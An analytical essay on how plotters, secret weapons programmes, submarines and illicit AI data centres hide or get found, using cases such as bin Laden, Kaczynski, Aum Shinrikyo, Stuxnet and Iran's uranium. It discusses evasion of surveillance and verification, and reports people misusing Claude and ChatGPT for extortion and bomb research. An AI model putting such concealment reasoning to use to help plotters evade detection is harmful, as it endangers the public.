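The missing lines were a clue only because of the earlier evidence. Most homes in Pakistan had no landline, and a rich family might avoid one because of a feud or a smuggling business. Suppose a house was 20 times as likely to have such walls and no landline if bin Laden lived there as if he did not. If the analysts already saw a one in ten chance that the courier was living with him, this would have raised it to about 70 per cent. For a random house among Pakistan's more than 20 million, the same evidence would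 raise the chance to only about one in a million.

The CIA then watched the compound from a house nearby. Laundry and other signs suggested that a third family lived there and never went out. A tall man often walked around the courtyard, but no camera caught his face clearly. After months of watching, officials put the probability that he was bin Laden at anywhere from about 40 to 95 per cent, and President Obama later said he had thought the odds were roughly even. American forces killed bin Laden in the house on 2 May 2011. He had lived there for more than five years, despite one of the largest intelligence efforts in history to find him.

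### Finding someone nobody suspects

Picking one person out of 330 million takes about 28 yes-or-no answers if each answer halves the number of candidates. Location trails and old comments supply these answers quickly, and they can be about anything, such as whether someone works near a particular antenna or likes sailing. To find an unknown plotter, however, an agency needs answers that differ between plotters and everyone else, but most of a person's data concern work, family and shopping.

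A common proposal is to look for people with unusual records. Suppose a system flags the most unusual 0.1 per cent of the 330 million residents, and plotters are ten times as likely as others to be among them. It would flag about 330,000 people, including ten of the 1,000 plotters. Night-shift workers, people with two households and foreign correspondents also have unusual records, and the NSA's model for finding couriers gave its highest score to a journalist.

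Inference also depends on how much data a person leaves behind. In another test by Lermen and colleagues, language models tried to match people's comments on a large Reddit film forum with their comments on smaller ones. With one match in ten wrong, the models correctly matched 48 per cent of the people who had mentioned at least ten of the same films in both places, but only 3 per cent of those who had mentioned one. According to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, four points in phone data singled out about 75 per cent of frequent callers in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, but only 37 per cent of the city's users called frequently. If the other users left too little data to match, four points would single out fewer than three in ten users overall.

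Where nearly everyone carries a phone, not carrying one might seem suspicious. In 2007, German police arrested Andrej Holm, a Berlin sociologist, on suspicion of belonging to a left-wing group that carried out arson attacks. He had come to their attention partly because his academic writing shared terms such as "gentrification" with the group's letters. Police also cited his going to a meeting without his mobile phone as evidence against him. He spent about three weeks in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2010.

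## Small groups and lone attackers who went undetected for years

Traffic analysis finds nothing when a plotter never contacts anyone about the plot. Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who had moved to a cabin in Montana, mailed or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people. The FBI identified him only after his brother came forward. The table compares him with other people who stayed free for years after committing serious crimes. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had thousands of members, so its case helps separate the effect of group size from that of police mistakes.

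| Case | People involved | Time at large | What the authorities already held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski, United States | 1 | 1978–1996 | Bomb parts, a rough outline of his life, millions of records | His brother recognised his ideas |
| 17 November, Greece | 15 convicted | 1975–2002 | Letters claiming the attacks, bullets from the same pistol | A bomb exploded early in a member's hands |
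| National Socialist Underground, Germany | 3, with helpers | 1998–2011 | Their names, their bomb workshop, informants among their friends | A bank robbery that went wrong |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | About 10,000 members, few of whom knew about the weapons | 1989–1995 | A defector's tip, complaints about fumes, traces of nerve gas in soil | Police raids after the Tokyo subway attack |
| Anthrax letters, United States | 1, according to the FBI | 2001–2008 | The source flask, its owner's working hours and medical history | Genetic tests that traced the spores to the flask |
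| Daniela Klette, Germany | 3 suspects | Early 1990s–2024 | Her name, photographs and DNA | A tip |

### Searches without a suspect

The FBI's task force on Kaczynski began in 1979 and grew to more than 150 people. According to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), investigators examined every bomb part they recovered and studied the victims' lives closely, but learned little. Kaczynski built his bombs from scrap and chose his victims at random from library research. Investigators rightly believed that the bomber had grown up in Chicago and later lived around Salt Lake City and San Francisco, but their theories about his job ranged from aircraft mechanic to scientist. Crime Library's *Ted Kaczynski* quotes the FBI's director as saying that they accumulated 82 million records over 17 years. Kaczynski was suspect number 2,416, according to the BBC's *'The Unabomber's ego may have led to his downfall'*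 (2026).

In 1995 Ted Kaczynski demanded that newspapers print his 35,000-word essay against modern technology. The FBI agreed to publication, hoping a reader would recognise the author, and thousands of people suggested suspects. Good Morning America reports that Kaczynski's sister-in-law, a philosophy professor, noticed ideas she knew from his letters. Her husband, David, gave the FBI letters and other papers by his brother. Analysts compared them with the essay and concluded that the same man had almost certainly written both. Most terrorism leads take weeks to check, but here the investigators had a long text to check the tip against.

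The anthrax inquiry also began without a suspect. In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) records more than 600,000 hours of work, 10,000 interviews and preliminary inquiries into 1,040 people. Agents swabbed 621 street mailboxes and took nearly a year to establish that the sender had used one in Princeton, New Jersey. They compared the letters with copies from 1,014 photocopiers near laboratories that held the anthrax strain, and found no match.

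Investigators first suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the army laboratory that kept the anthrax strain. He seemed to know how to carry out an anthrax attack by post, and he had filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic used against the disease. But biodefence researchers often invent such scenarios for training, and he was taking the antibiotic for a persistent infection. In 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

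Investigators eventually used genetic tests to reduce the number of people they had to consider. In 2007 they traced the spores to a single flask that Hatfill had never had access to. Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the same laboratory, had created its contents. Ordinary police work was then enough to identify a suspect among the few people with access to the flask. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which he had not done regularly before and did not do afterwards. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

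No court tested the evidence against Bruce Ivins over the 2001 anthrax mailings. A National Academies committee that reviewed the FBI's methods concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from (*Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The case against Ivins also depends on his working hours, his emails and his behaviour under investigation.

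If Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, his employer had a better chance of stopping him than any search of the public. An expert panel that studied his psychiatric records concluded that he should never have had access to anthrax. ABC News (2011) quotes its finding that the information was "readily available in the medical record" to anyone who had pursued it. CBS News reported that the army gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters. Checking the people who handle a dangerous organism is much easier than searching a country, because there are few of them and they all already have the means to do harm.

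### Police who had the evidence and misread it

The National Socialist Underground consisted of three German neo-Nazis, Uwe Mundlos, Uwe Böhnhardt and Beate Zschäpe. In January 1998 police found pipe bombs in a garage that Zschäpe rented in Jena, but the three went into hiding. Between 2000 and 2007 the group murdered eight men of Turkish origin, a Greek man and a policewoman. The killers shot the nine men with the same pistol, so detectives knew those murders were connected. They assumed a feud between criminal gangs and spent years looking for the victims' supposed links to drug dealing. In 2006 a profiler for the Bavarian police suggested that the killer might simply hate Turks, but police still put most of their effort into the gang theory.

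Several German intelligence services paid informants in the neo-Nazi scene around the fugitives Mundlos, Böhnhardt and Zschäpe. In 1998 an informant for the state of Brandenburg reported that three neo-Nazis in hiding were looking for weapons. Brandenburg's service refused to let the police use his report because that might have exposed him. The group went undetected until November 2011, when police found the men's camper van after a bank robbery. Mundlos and Böhnhardt killed themselves, and Zschäpe gave herself up four days later.

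Aum Shinrikyo was a much easier target for investigators. In 1989 members of the sect murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was preparing cases against it, along with his wife and baby son. Police found an Aum badge in the family's flat but treated the case as a disappearance. A few months later one of the murderers left the sect and anonymously sent the police a map showing where the baby was buried. Officers dug there, found nothing and gave up.

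In June 1994 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the town of Matsumoto and killed seven people. Police suspected a local man who had reported the attack and whose wife was in a coma from the gas. That summer, people living near an Aum compound complained of fumes, and in November tests found traces of sarin by-products in the soil there. The police were wary of investigating a religious organisation, and each prefecture's force handled its own part of the case. They planned raids for 22 March 1995. Aum learned that raids were coming, and on 20 March its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least thirteen people.

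Brandenburg's intelligence service and the Japanese police each held information that could have led to an arrest, but someone decided not to use it or not to pursue it further. Neither case supports the idea that criminals escape because the state collects too little information.

### Links, defectors and mistakes

Aum's record of leaks is typical of a large group. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 3 people form 3 pairs, 15 form 105 and 150 form 11,175. Each pair that communicates can have its messages intercepted, and each arrested member may be able to name the others.

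17 November, a Greek Marxist group, was small enough that its members went undetected for more than 26 years. It killed 23 people, starting with the CIA's station chief in Athens in 1975. In June 2002 a bomb exploded early in the hands of Savvas Xiros, a member who painted icons for a living. Police followed clues from him to the group's hideouts and within weeks had arrested most of its members, including two of his brothers. Recruiting relatives had helped the group stay secret, but it also helped police find the other members quickly once they had caught one.

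The pair formula gives only the maximum number of links within a group, since a cautious group does not use them all. It also leaves out links to friends and relatives. In 2014 Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert published a study of 119 terrorists who had acted alone or nearly so. In 64 per cent of the cases, the attacker had told family or friends that he intended to do something. All 119 had come to public attention, so the figure may not hold for those who never did.

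Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret can last. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Let p be the chance that any one person who knows the secret gives it away in a year, by accident or on purpose. If N people know it, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this number as the average rate of leaks per year. The chance that the secret is out after t years is then

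L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

When few people know the secret, this is close to 1 − e^(−pNt), so the risk depends on the total person-years of silence required.

Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one insider leaks a secret in a given year, from three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out. For PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, he counted the agency's whole staff of 30,000 over six years. A one-half chance of exposure in six years means about 0.12 leaks a year (ln 2 / 6), or roughly four a year per million people.

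| Exposed secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Even at the lowest of these rates, at most 1,257 people can keep a secret for ten years, or 125 for a century, with less than a 5 per cent risk of a leak.

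Readers soon criticized the mathematics, some of them in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016). The original formula was wrong for groups whose members die or leave because it applied the group's current size to the whole period, so the chance that a secret had already leaked could fall as people died. Five weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced it with a formula that adds up the risk over time, which did not change the results for groups of constant size. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected formula with the same lowest leak rate.

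The model also has a smaller flaw. It uses a probability as its yearly leak rate, so the rate can never exceed one leak a year. In the model, even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a year. For small groups the difference is negligible.

The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the conspiracies that were never exposed, so a sample of exposed ones may make secrets look more fragile than they are. If only one in ten secrets like PRISM leaked within six years, rather than one in two, the estimated rate would fall by a factor of about seven. Grimes admits that the sample may be biased in this way, but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. High headcounts do lower the estimated rate. If only 300 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, the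 rate would have been a hundred times higher. Nobody knows which error is larger, and the three cases are also very different from each other. Doctors published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret.

Hagen has two further objections that apply directly to plots. A leak does not always expose a conspiracy, because the person who hears it may not believe it, as happened with the map the Aum defector sent. And a conspiracy needs to stay secret only until it achieves its purpose, which for a bomb plot may be a few months.

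Grimes's rates give a chance of between 0.02 and 1 per cent that the National Socialist Underground, three people who hid for almost 14 years, would be exposed from within. That is probably too low for people who rob banks, have helpers and live among neighbours. But it is believable that small groups are rarely exposed from within, because most of the risk in a large group comes from its size. When the members are few and committed, the police usually have to wait for a mistake or a tip from someone outside the group.

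### What a small group gives up

Small groups usually lack the skills and labour to do the most serious harm. Kaczynski, 17 November and the National Socialist Underground killed 36 people between them, and each was active for between 13 and 27 years. None of them came close to being able to destroy a city, as advocates of universal monitoring fear an individual could.

Aum wanted to kill on a far larger scale, which made it harder to hide. Its weapons work produced most of the evidence against it, including fumes, contaminated soil and people who left the sect. It had trained scientists, tens of millions of dollars and a factory built to make sarin by the ton, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. When members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo roof in 1993, they used a harmless vaccine strain. The sarin they released on the subway was impure and made in a hurry.

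A group's size is a poor guide to its capability when it can use something that others have built. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh, with one main accomplice, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a lorry full of fertiliser and fuel. The September 11 hijackers used commercial airliners. According to the Department of Justice, Ivins was among the very few researchers in the country able to make anthrax spores as pure as those in the 2001 letters, and the army had supplied his equipment. Police therefore cannot assume that a small group is harmless, although outsiders who try to build an advanced weapon from nothing will normally need a larger group.

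In the simplified form of Grimes's model, the chance of a leak depends on how many person-years of work the plot takes. Suppose a weapon takes 60 person-years, and each person has a 1 per cent chance a year of giving the plot away. Three people would need 20 years and thirty people would need two, but the chance of a leak is about 45 per cent in both cases. The smaller group has no advantage unless it can reduce the work. If a machine did nine tenths of it, the chance of a leak would fall to about 6 per cent.

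### Whether AI loosens the trade-off

AI has gone furthest in replacing accomplices in computer crime, which needs no physical materials. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to write the ransom demands. Anthropic judged that this would previously have taken a team. Outsiders cannot check the details of the company's account of its own product's misuse, but language models are good at the tasks it listed.

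The evidence is weaker for physical attacks. On 1 January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosives. That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and investigators found that he had also consulted a chat program. Each attack killed only the attacker. Both men could probably have found the same information with a search engine, and the Palm Springs bomber still got chemicals from another man, according to prosecutors.

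The research organisation Active Site ran the most careful test in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic code. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Of the people with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core steps, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Those with the models did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks. Overall, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a reduction of a quarter to an increase of about 160 per cent.

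The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 could not give a novice the skills of a virologist. It is weaker evidence about later, more capable models, and it provides little evidence about people who already have some training. Someone like Aum's chief chemist, who had a master's degree and needed help with a few difficult steps, might benefit far more than a beginner. AI can reduce the labour needed to learn a method or find an error in a calculation, but it does not hide a delivery of chemicals or the smell of a factory.

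An AI assistant that runs on a company's computers also leaves a record of what a plotter asked. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI disclosed afterwards that it had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided against it because they saw no sign of an imminent attack. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent stories or vent their anger, so its reviewers face the same low base rate as an intelligence agency. They also can't see what a person asks a model that runs on his own computer.

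### Whether the same people would escape today

Kaczynski had no telephone or electricity in his cabin, and everyone else in the table committed their first crimes before smartphones, so their success is weak evidence about what someone could hide now. Repeated attacks in particular have become easier to trace. If one German in 1,000 had left a phone or card record near each of the National Socialist Underground's murders on the day it happened, then by chance fewer than one person in the country would be expected to have been near a given three murders in different cities.

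German detectives tried comparisons of this kind. They collected roughly 30 million records and did not find the group, whose members lived and rented vehicles under other people's names. Denser data would have made it harder to hide this way, because a phone or a face can connect someone to several places even when the name is false. But the method works only after several attacks, so it cannot help against someone who plans only one.

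In the anthrax case, number-plate cameras or phone records might have shown that the sender was near the mailbox in Princeton. But investigators would have had to find the mailbox first, and by then the companies holding the records might have deleted them. Tracing the spores to a flask would certainly be faster now that scientists can read a bacterium's whole genome in about a day, and would probably take weeks or months instead of six years. Kaczynski would be harder to find. Language models can match anonymous comments to other writing by the same person, but his other writing was in letters to his relatives and in a trunk at the family home, where agents later found a handwritten essay from 1971 containing many of the same ideas as his manifesto.

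Daniela Klette was still in hiding in the age of smartphones. DW reports that German prosecutors accuse her of taking part in attacks by the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, in the early 1990s. The group disbanded in 1998, but robberies allegedly paid for her life in hiding until 2016. Investigators had her name, old photographs and DNA from a robbery while she was living in Berlin under a false identity.

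In late 2023 Michael Colborne, a journalist helping a German podcast, put old pictures of Klette into a commercial face-search website. Within about half an hour he found recent photographs of a woman who looked like her at a Berlin dance and martial arts club. Police arrested Klette in February 2024, though they credited a tip from the public. In 2026 a court sentenced her to 13 years in prison for armed robbery and other crimes.

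Colborne already had a face to look for, but having one does not guarantee success. Ernst-Volker Staub and Burkhard Garweg, the two men suspected of committing the robberies with her, were on the same wanted posters and, according to Tanno, were still at large when the court sentenced her.

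## Hiding behind air gaps, underground and under water

People living near Aum Shinrikyo's compound noticed its fumes months before the police raid. Any site that does physical work takes in power and materials, gives off heat, sound or waste, and needs people and vehicles to come and go. Outsiders can try to measure each of these. A barrier such as rock or sea water weakens some signals enormously and barely affects others, so a searcher has to rely on the signals that get through.

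| Barrier | Signals it mostly stops | Signals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap around a computer | Network traffic, remote hacking | People, memory sticks, deliveries, electricity use |
| Rock above a tunnel | Light, radio, the heat and noise of machines | Excavated earth, roads, entrances, warm air from vents |
| Sea water above a submarine | Light, radio, radar | Sound and, at short range, a magnetic disturbance |

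### Computers with no connection

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from all others. It defeats wiretaps and remote hacking because there is no connection to tap or break in through. According to American officials, Osama bin Laden typed messages on a computer with no internet connection, and his courier carried them on a memory stick to a distant internet café. The commandos who killed him found about a hundred memory sticks in the house.

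The best-known attack across an air gap used Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. It targeted Natanz, an Iranian plant with thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the uranium used in reactors and bombs from the heavier, more common kind. The small industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection.

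Stuxnet copied itself through memory sticks and local networks. Each copy kept a log of the machines it had passed through, and the security company Symantec used these logs to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran. Other researchers later identified several of them as industrial engineering firms, so the attackers were probably relying on a contractor to carry the worm into the plant. In 2019 journalists reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who supplied details of the plant and helped get the worm in. The worm sped up the plant's centrifuges, slowed them almost to a stop, and hid these changes from the engineers. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010, and outside analysts think the worm had damaged many of them.

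Before they began, the attackers behind Stuxnet knew who supplied the Natanz enrichment plant and what type of motor it used. The worm reached about 100,000 computers around the world, but it was built to recognise one arrangement of equipment and did no damage elsewhere. It could not have found a plant the attackers didn't already know about. An air gap is therefore a serious obstacle for an agency trying to search everybody, though only a modest one for a state that has chosen its target.

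Researchers have also shown in laboratories that isolated computers leak information through side channels such as sound, light, heat and radio waves. Most of the methods tested work only over short distances, carry little data and need malicious software on the computer first. These leaks matter to people guarding a known room but hardly help an agency that doesn't know where to listen.

### What shows through rock

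Heat takes roughly d²/α to spread through rock of thickness d, where α is the rock's thermal diffusivity, about one millionth of a square metre per second for granite. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow lies under about 80 metres of rock, so warmth from the hall would need around 200 years to reach the surface, and a thermal camera cannot detect the hall through the mountain. The rock also carries heat away too slowly to cool the hall, so the operators have to blow or pump the heat out, and a thermal image may show a warm vent or outflow.

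Seismometers detect explosions very well. Stations around the world recorded North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, although it released less energy than 1,000 tons of TNT. Tunnel blasting is much weaker and resembles quarry blasting, and vibration from machinery becomes indistinguishable from background vibration within a few kilometres at most.

Digging is much harder to hide. A tunnel 500 metres long, 8 metres wide and 8 metres high produces about 48,000 cubic metres of loose rock, or nearly 5,000 lorry loads, and the lorries need a road. Satellite pictures can therefore date construction precisely without revealing its purpose. In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programmes, described a new underground complex at Behjatabad in central Iran. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة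 تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026), the first earthworks appeared between 7 and 12 December 2025, a road to the tunnel area on 11 January, heaps of excavated rock on 28 April, and a second tunnel area on 12 June.

The institute could not tell what the complex was for, but it noted the unusual speed of the work and said that "a nuclear purpose cannot be ruled out" (The Times of Israel, *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility*, 2026). Iran has many fortified tunnels, some of them for missiles, so another tunnel is weak evidence of a nuclear plant. Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex* (2026) adds that no evidence connects the site with Iran's enriched uranium. Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, is more suspicious because in 2020 Iran announced a centrifuge assembly hall in the mountains there. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick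 in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building there in 2026 than at any time in the site's history. Even there, satellite images show only how fast the work is going.

### How four secret programmes came to light

The table compares the four best-documented cases.

| Programme | What outsiders could see | What revealed its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | Industrial buildings, and a research centre open to inspectors | A defector, inspections after the war, captured documents |
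| Natanz, Iran, 2002 | Large halls under construction | An announcement by an exiled opposition group |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A plain square building near the Euphrates | Photographs taken inside it |
| Fordow, Iran, 2009 | Tunnel entrances in a mountainside | Several years of spying, reportedly including a source in Tehran |

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, regularly visited Iraq's declared research centre in the 1980s while Iraq was secretly enriching uranium elsewhere. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and inspectors found more than twenty after the war. An Iraqi engineer who had defected told the Americans about large electromagnetic machines for separating uranium, a method that Western experts considered obsolete. That June, inspectors photographed lorries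 hurrying the machines out of a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, the government revealed more and handed over a huge archive it had been hiding.

At a press conference in August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, said there was a nuclear fuel plant at Natanz. Analysts in Washington then used commercial satellite pictures to work out that the site was for uranium enrichment. The source of the group's information is uncertain, though some accounts suggest that a foreign agency supplied it. American intelligence may already have known about the site.

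American analysts noticed a building in Syria on satellite pictures, but could not identify it because walls and a false roof hid the shape of the reactor inside. In 2007, according to *The New Yorker*, Israeli agents copied photographs of the interior from the computer of Syria's top nuclear official while he was visiting Vienna. Israel bombed the building that September. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that it had very likely been a reactor.

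President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed Fordow in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant days earlier, apparently aware that they knew of it. In 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defence minister whom Iran had just executed, had told the British about the plant in 2008. Akbari had said that interrogators tortured him into confessing to espionage.

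In each case a person or document from inside seems to have supplied information that the pictures could not, although for Natanz and Fordow the evidence is mostly secondhand. Governments may also credit spies to protect a technical source, or credit a technical source to protect spies. The sample includes only programmes that outsiders exposed. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a site in the Kalahari desert where South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear weapon. South Africa abandoned the site but later built six bombs, and the world had no confirmation of them until 1993, when South Africa's president announced that the country had already dismantled them.

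### Where Iran's uranium is now

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and bombs generally use about 90 per cent. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attacks nine days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) notes that inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of this stockpile. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that it would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA measure if enriched further, and that the agency and Western powers believe most of it survived the attacks.

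In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA says inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The agency says it therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it. This missing evidence does not mean that Iran is building a bomb, but the IAEA's board was worried enough to refer Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

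Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. Their measurements, together with seals and cameras, gave the agency an unbroken record of where the material was, which it calls continuity of knowledge. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November it had not checked Iran's stock for 17 months. It has also had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it can't estimate how many centrifuges Iran could install in a hidden plant.

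Satellites cannot fill that gap. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the material, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing. The 60 per cent stockpile is a compound of uranium and fluorine that would occupy about 130 litres as a solid, less than a bathtub. It uses no power and gives off far too little radiation for a satellite to detect, so only its movement might reveal it, and an ordinary van could carry it.

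The agency cannot pinpoint even a plant that Iran told it about. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in the tunnels.

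Iran says that it cannot allow normal inspections while the United States threatens further attacks, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling". The American government is offering $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests that it too expects to get the missing answers from a person.

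### Listening for submarines

Sea water absorbs light and radio waves within a short distance, but sound can travel across an ocean. Navies therefore search for submarines mainly with passive sonar, which means listening without sending out a pulse. The passive sonar equation gives the margin by which a listener can detect a submarine:

SE = SL − TL − NL + DI − DT

SE is the signal excess, and detection is likely when it is above zero. SL is the source level, the loudness of the submarine one metre away. TL is the transmission loss on the way to the sensor. NL is the noise level of the sea. DI is the directivity index, the advantage a sensor gains by listening in one direction. DT is the detection threshold, how far the signal must stand out from the noise for a given rate of false alarms. All are in decibels, where an increase of 10 means ten times the power.

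If sound spreads out evenly in all directions, the transmission loss in decibels is 20 × log10(r), with r in metres. Suppose a submarine has a source level of 130 decibels, the noise level is 60, the directivity index is 25 and the detection threshold is 5. The sensor can then tolerate a loss of 130 − 60 + 25 − 5 = 90 decibels, which corresponds to a range of 10^(90/20) metres, or 31.6 kilometres. Making the submarine 10 decibels quieter cuts the range to 10 kilometres. Each sensor then covers a tenth of the area, so a navy needs ten times as many to cover the ocean's 361 million square kilometres.

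| Source level | Range | Area each sensor covers | Sensors to cover the ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 dB | 31.6 km | 3,140 km² | about 115,000 |
| 120 dB | 10 km | 314 km² | about 1.15 million |
| 110 dB | 3.2 km | 31 km² | about 11.5 million |

These are minimum numbers, because circles have to overlap by about a fifth to leave no gaps. Real oceans also bend sound, which creates zones close to a submarine where it can't be heard and zones far away where it is audible again.

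During the Cold War, American arrays on the seabed could follow noisy Soviet submarines over hundreds of kilometres. John Walker, an American navy communications specialist, sold secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, and probably helped Soviet commanders realise how easily the Americans were tracking them. Later Soviet submarines were far quieter.

Several nuclear powers rely on missile submarines that an enemy cannot find. For decades, people have predicted that the oceans will become "transparent", which would make these submarines easier to find. In 2020 Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged it likely that this would happen by the 2050s, because they expected many kinds of sensors, and the processing of their data, to improve faster than submarines' means of hiding. Owen Coté of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had argued in 2019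 that American missile submarines would remain very hard to find.

Cheap sensors would help less than the table implies. About 4,000 drifting floats already measure the ocean's temperature and saltiness. At roughly $20,000 each, a million of them would cost about $20 billion, which a great power could afford. But the example assumes 25 decibels of directivity, which comes from a long array of microphones. A small float has hardly any directivity, so the range for detecting the louder submarine shrinks to about 1.8 kilometres and the number of sensors needed grows to 36 million. The floats would also have to run on batteries and send their data to shore, and an enemy could sink them or cause false alarms by playing recordings of submarines.

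AI could lower the detection threshold by learning what the background sounds like and combining data from many sensors. Each 10 decibels gained would cancel 10 decibels of quieting, and the number of sensors needed would fall tenfold again. Gains this large are hard to get with the simplest method, listening for longer. Random noise averages out with the square root of time, so a sensor has to listen a hundred times as long to hear a submarine ten times fainter, and a submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour crosses a circle 20 kilometres wide in a little over two hours. False alarms would also multiply, since 1.15 million sensors that each raised one a month would produce about 38,000 a day.

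Sensors that don't rely on sound have other limits. A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector ten times as sensitive reaches only about 2.2 times as far. Radar satellites might pick up faint patterns that a submarine leaves on the surface, but wind and waves produce similar ones.

The case for transparency is much stronger close to land. A navy doesn't have to watch the whole ocean if it knows which harbour a submarine leaves from and which strait it must pass through, and once it has found the submarine it can try to follow it. Countries with allies near those straits have an advantage, which is one reason Chinese submarines may be easier to find than American ones. In the open ocean, physics still makes the quietest submarines hard to find. To destroy them all before they could fire, an enemy would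 have to know where every one was at the same moment.

### A secret data centre

Governments might one day agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, and a country that broke the agreement would need to hide a data centre, which would be very difficult at present. A hundred thousand of the AI chips that were standard in 2024, with their servers and cooling, draw about 150 megawatts, whereas an enrichment plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year might need a few hundred kilowatts. Nearly all of the data centre's power turns into heat. Spread over ten hectares, that heat would amount to 1,500 watts per square metre, more than the midday sun delivers. Removing it by evaporating water would take about 5,400 tonnes of water a day.

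If the building were underground, it would still need power and would still have to release its heat into air or water. Like the tunnels in Iran, however, the site would be easier to find than to identify. An aluminium smelter or an ordinary data centre can draw as much electricity, and a thermal image cannot show whether chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. But most countries have at most a few hundred sites this large, so inspectors could visit them one by one if the government let them in.

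That advantage may not last. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Chips have also become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. The table is based on both trends continuing and on 100,000 chips being just enough to train a particular model today.

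| Years from now | Chips of the 2024 type needed for the same model | Power needed with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 150 MW |
| 2 | 12,500 | about 10 MW |
| 4 | about 1,600 | about 0.6 MW |
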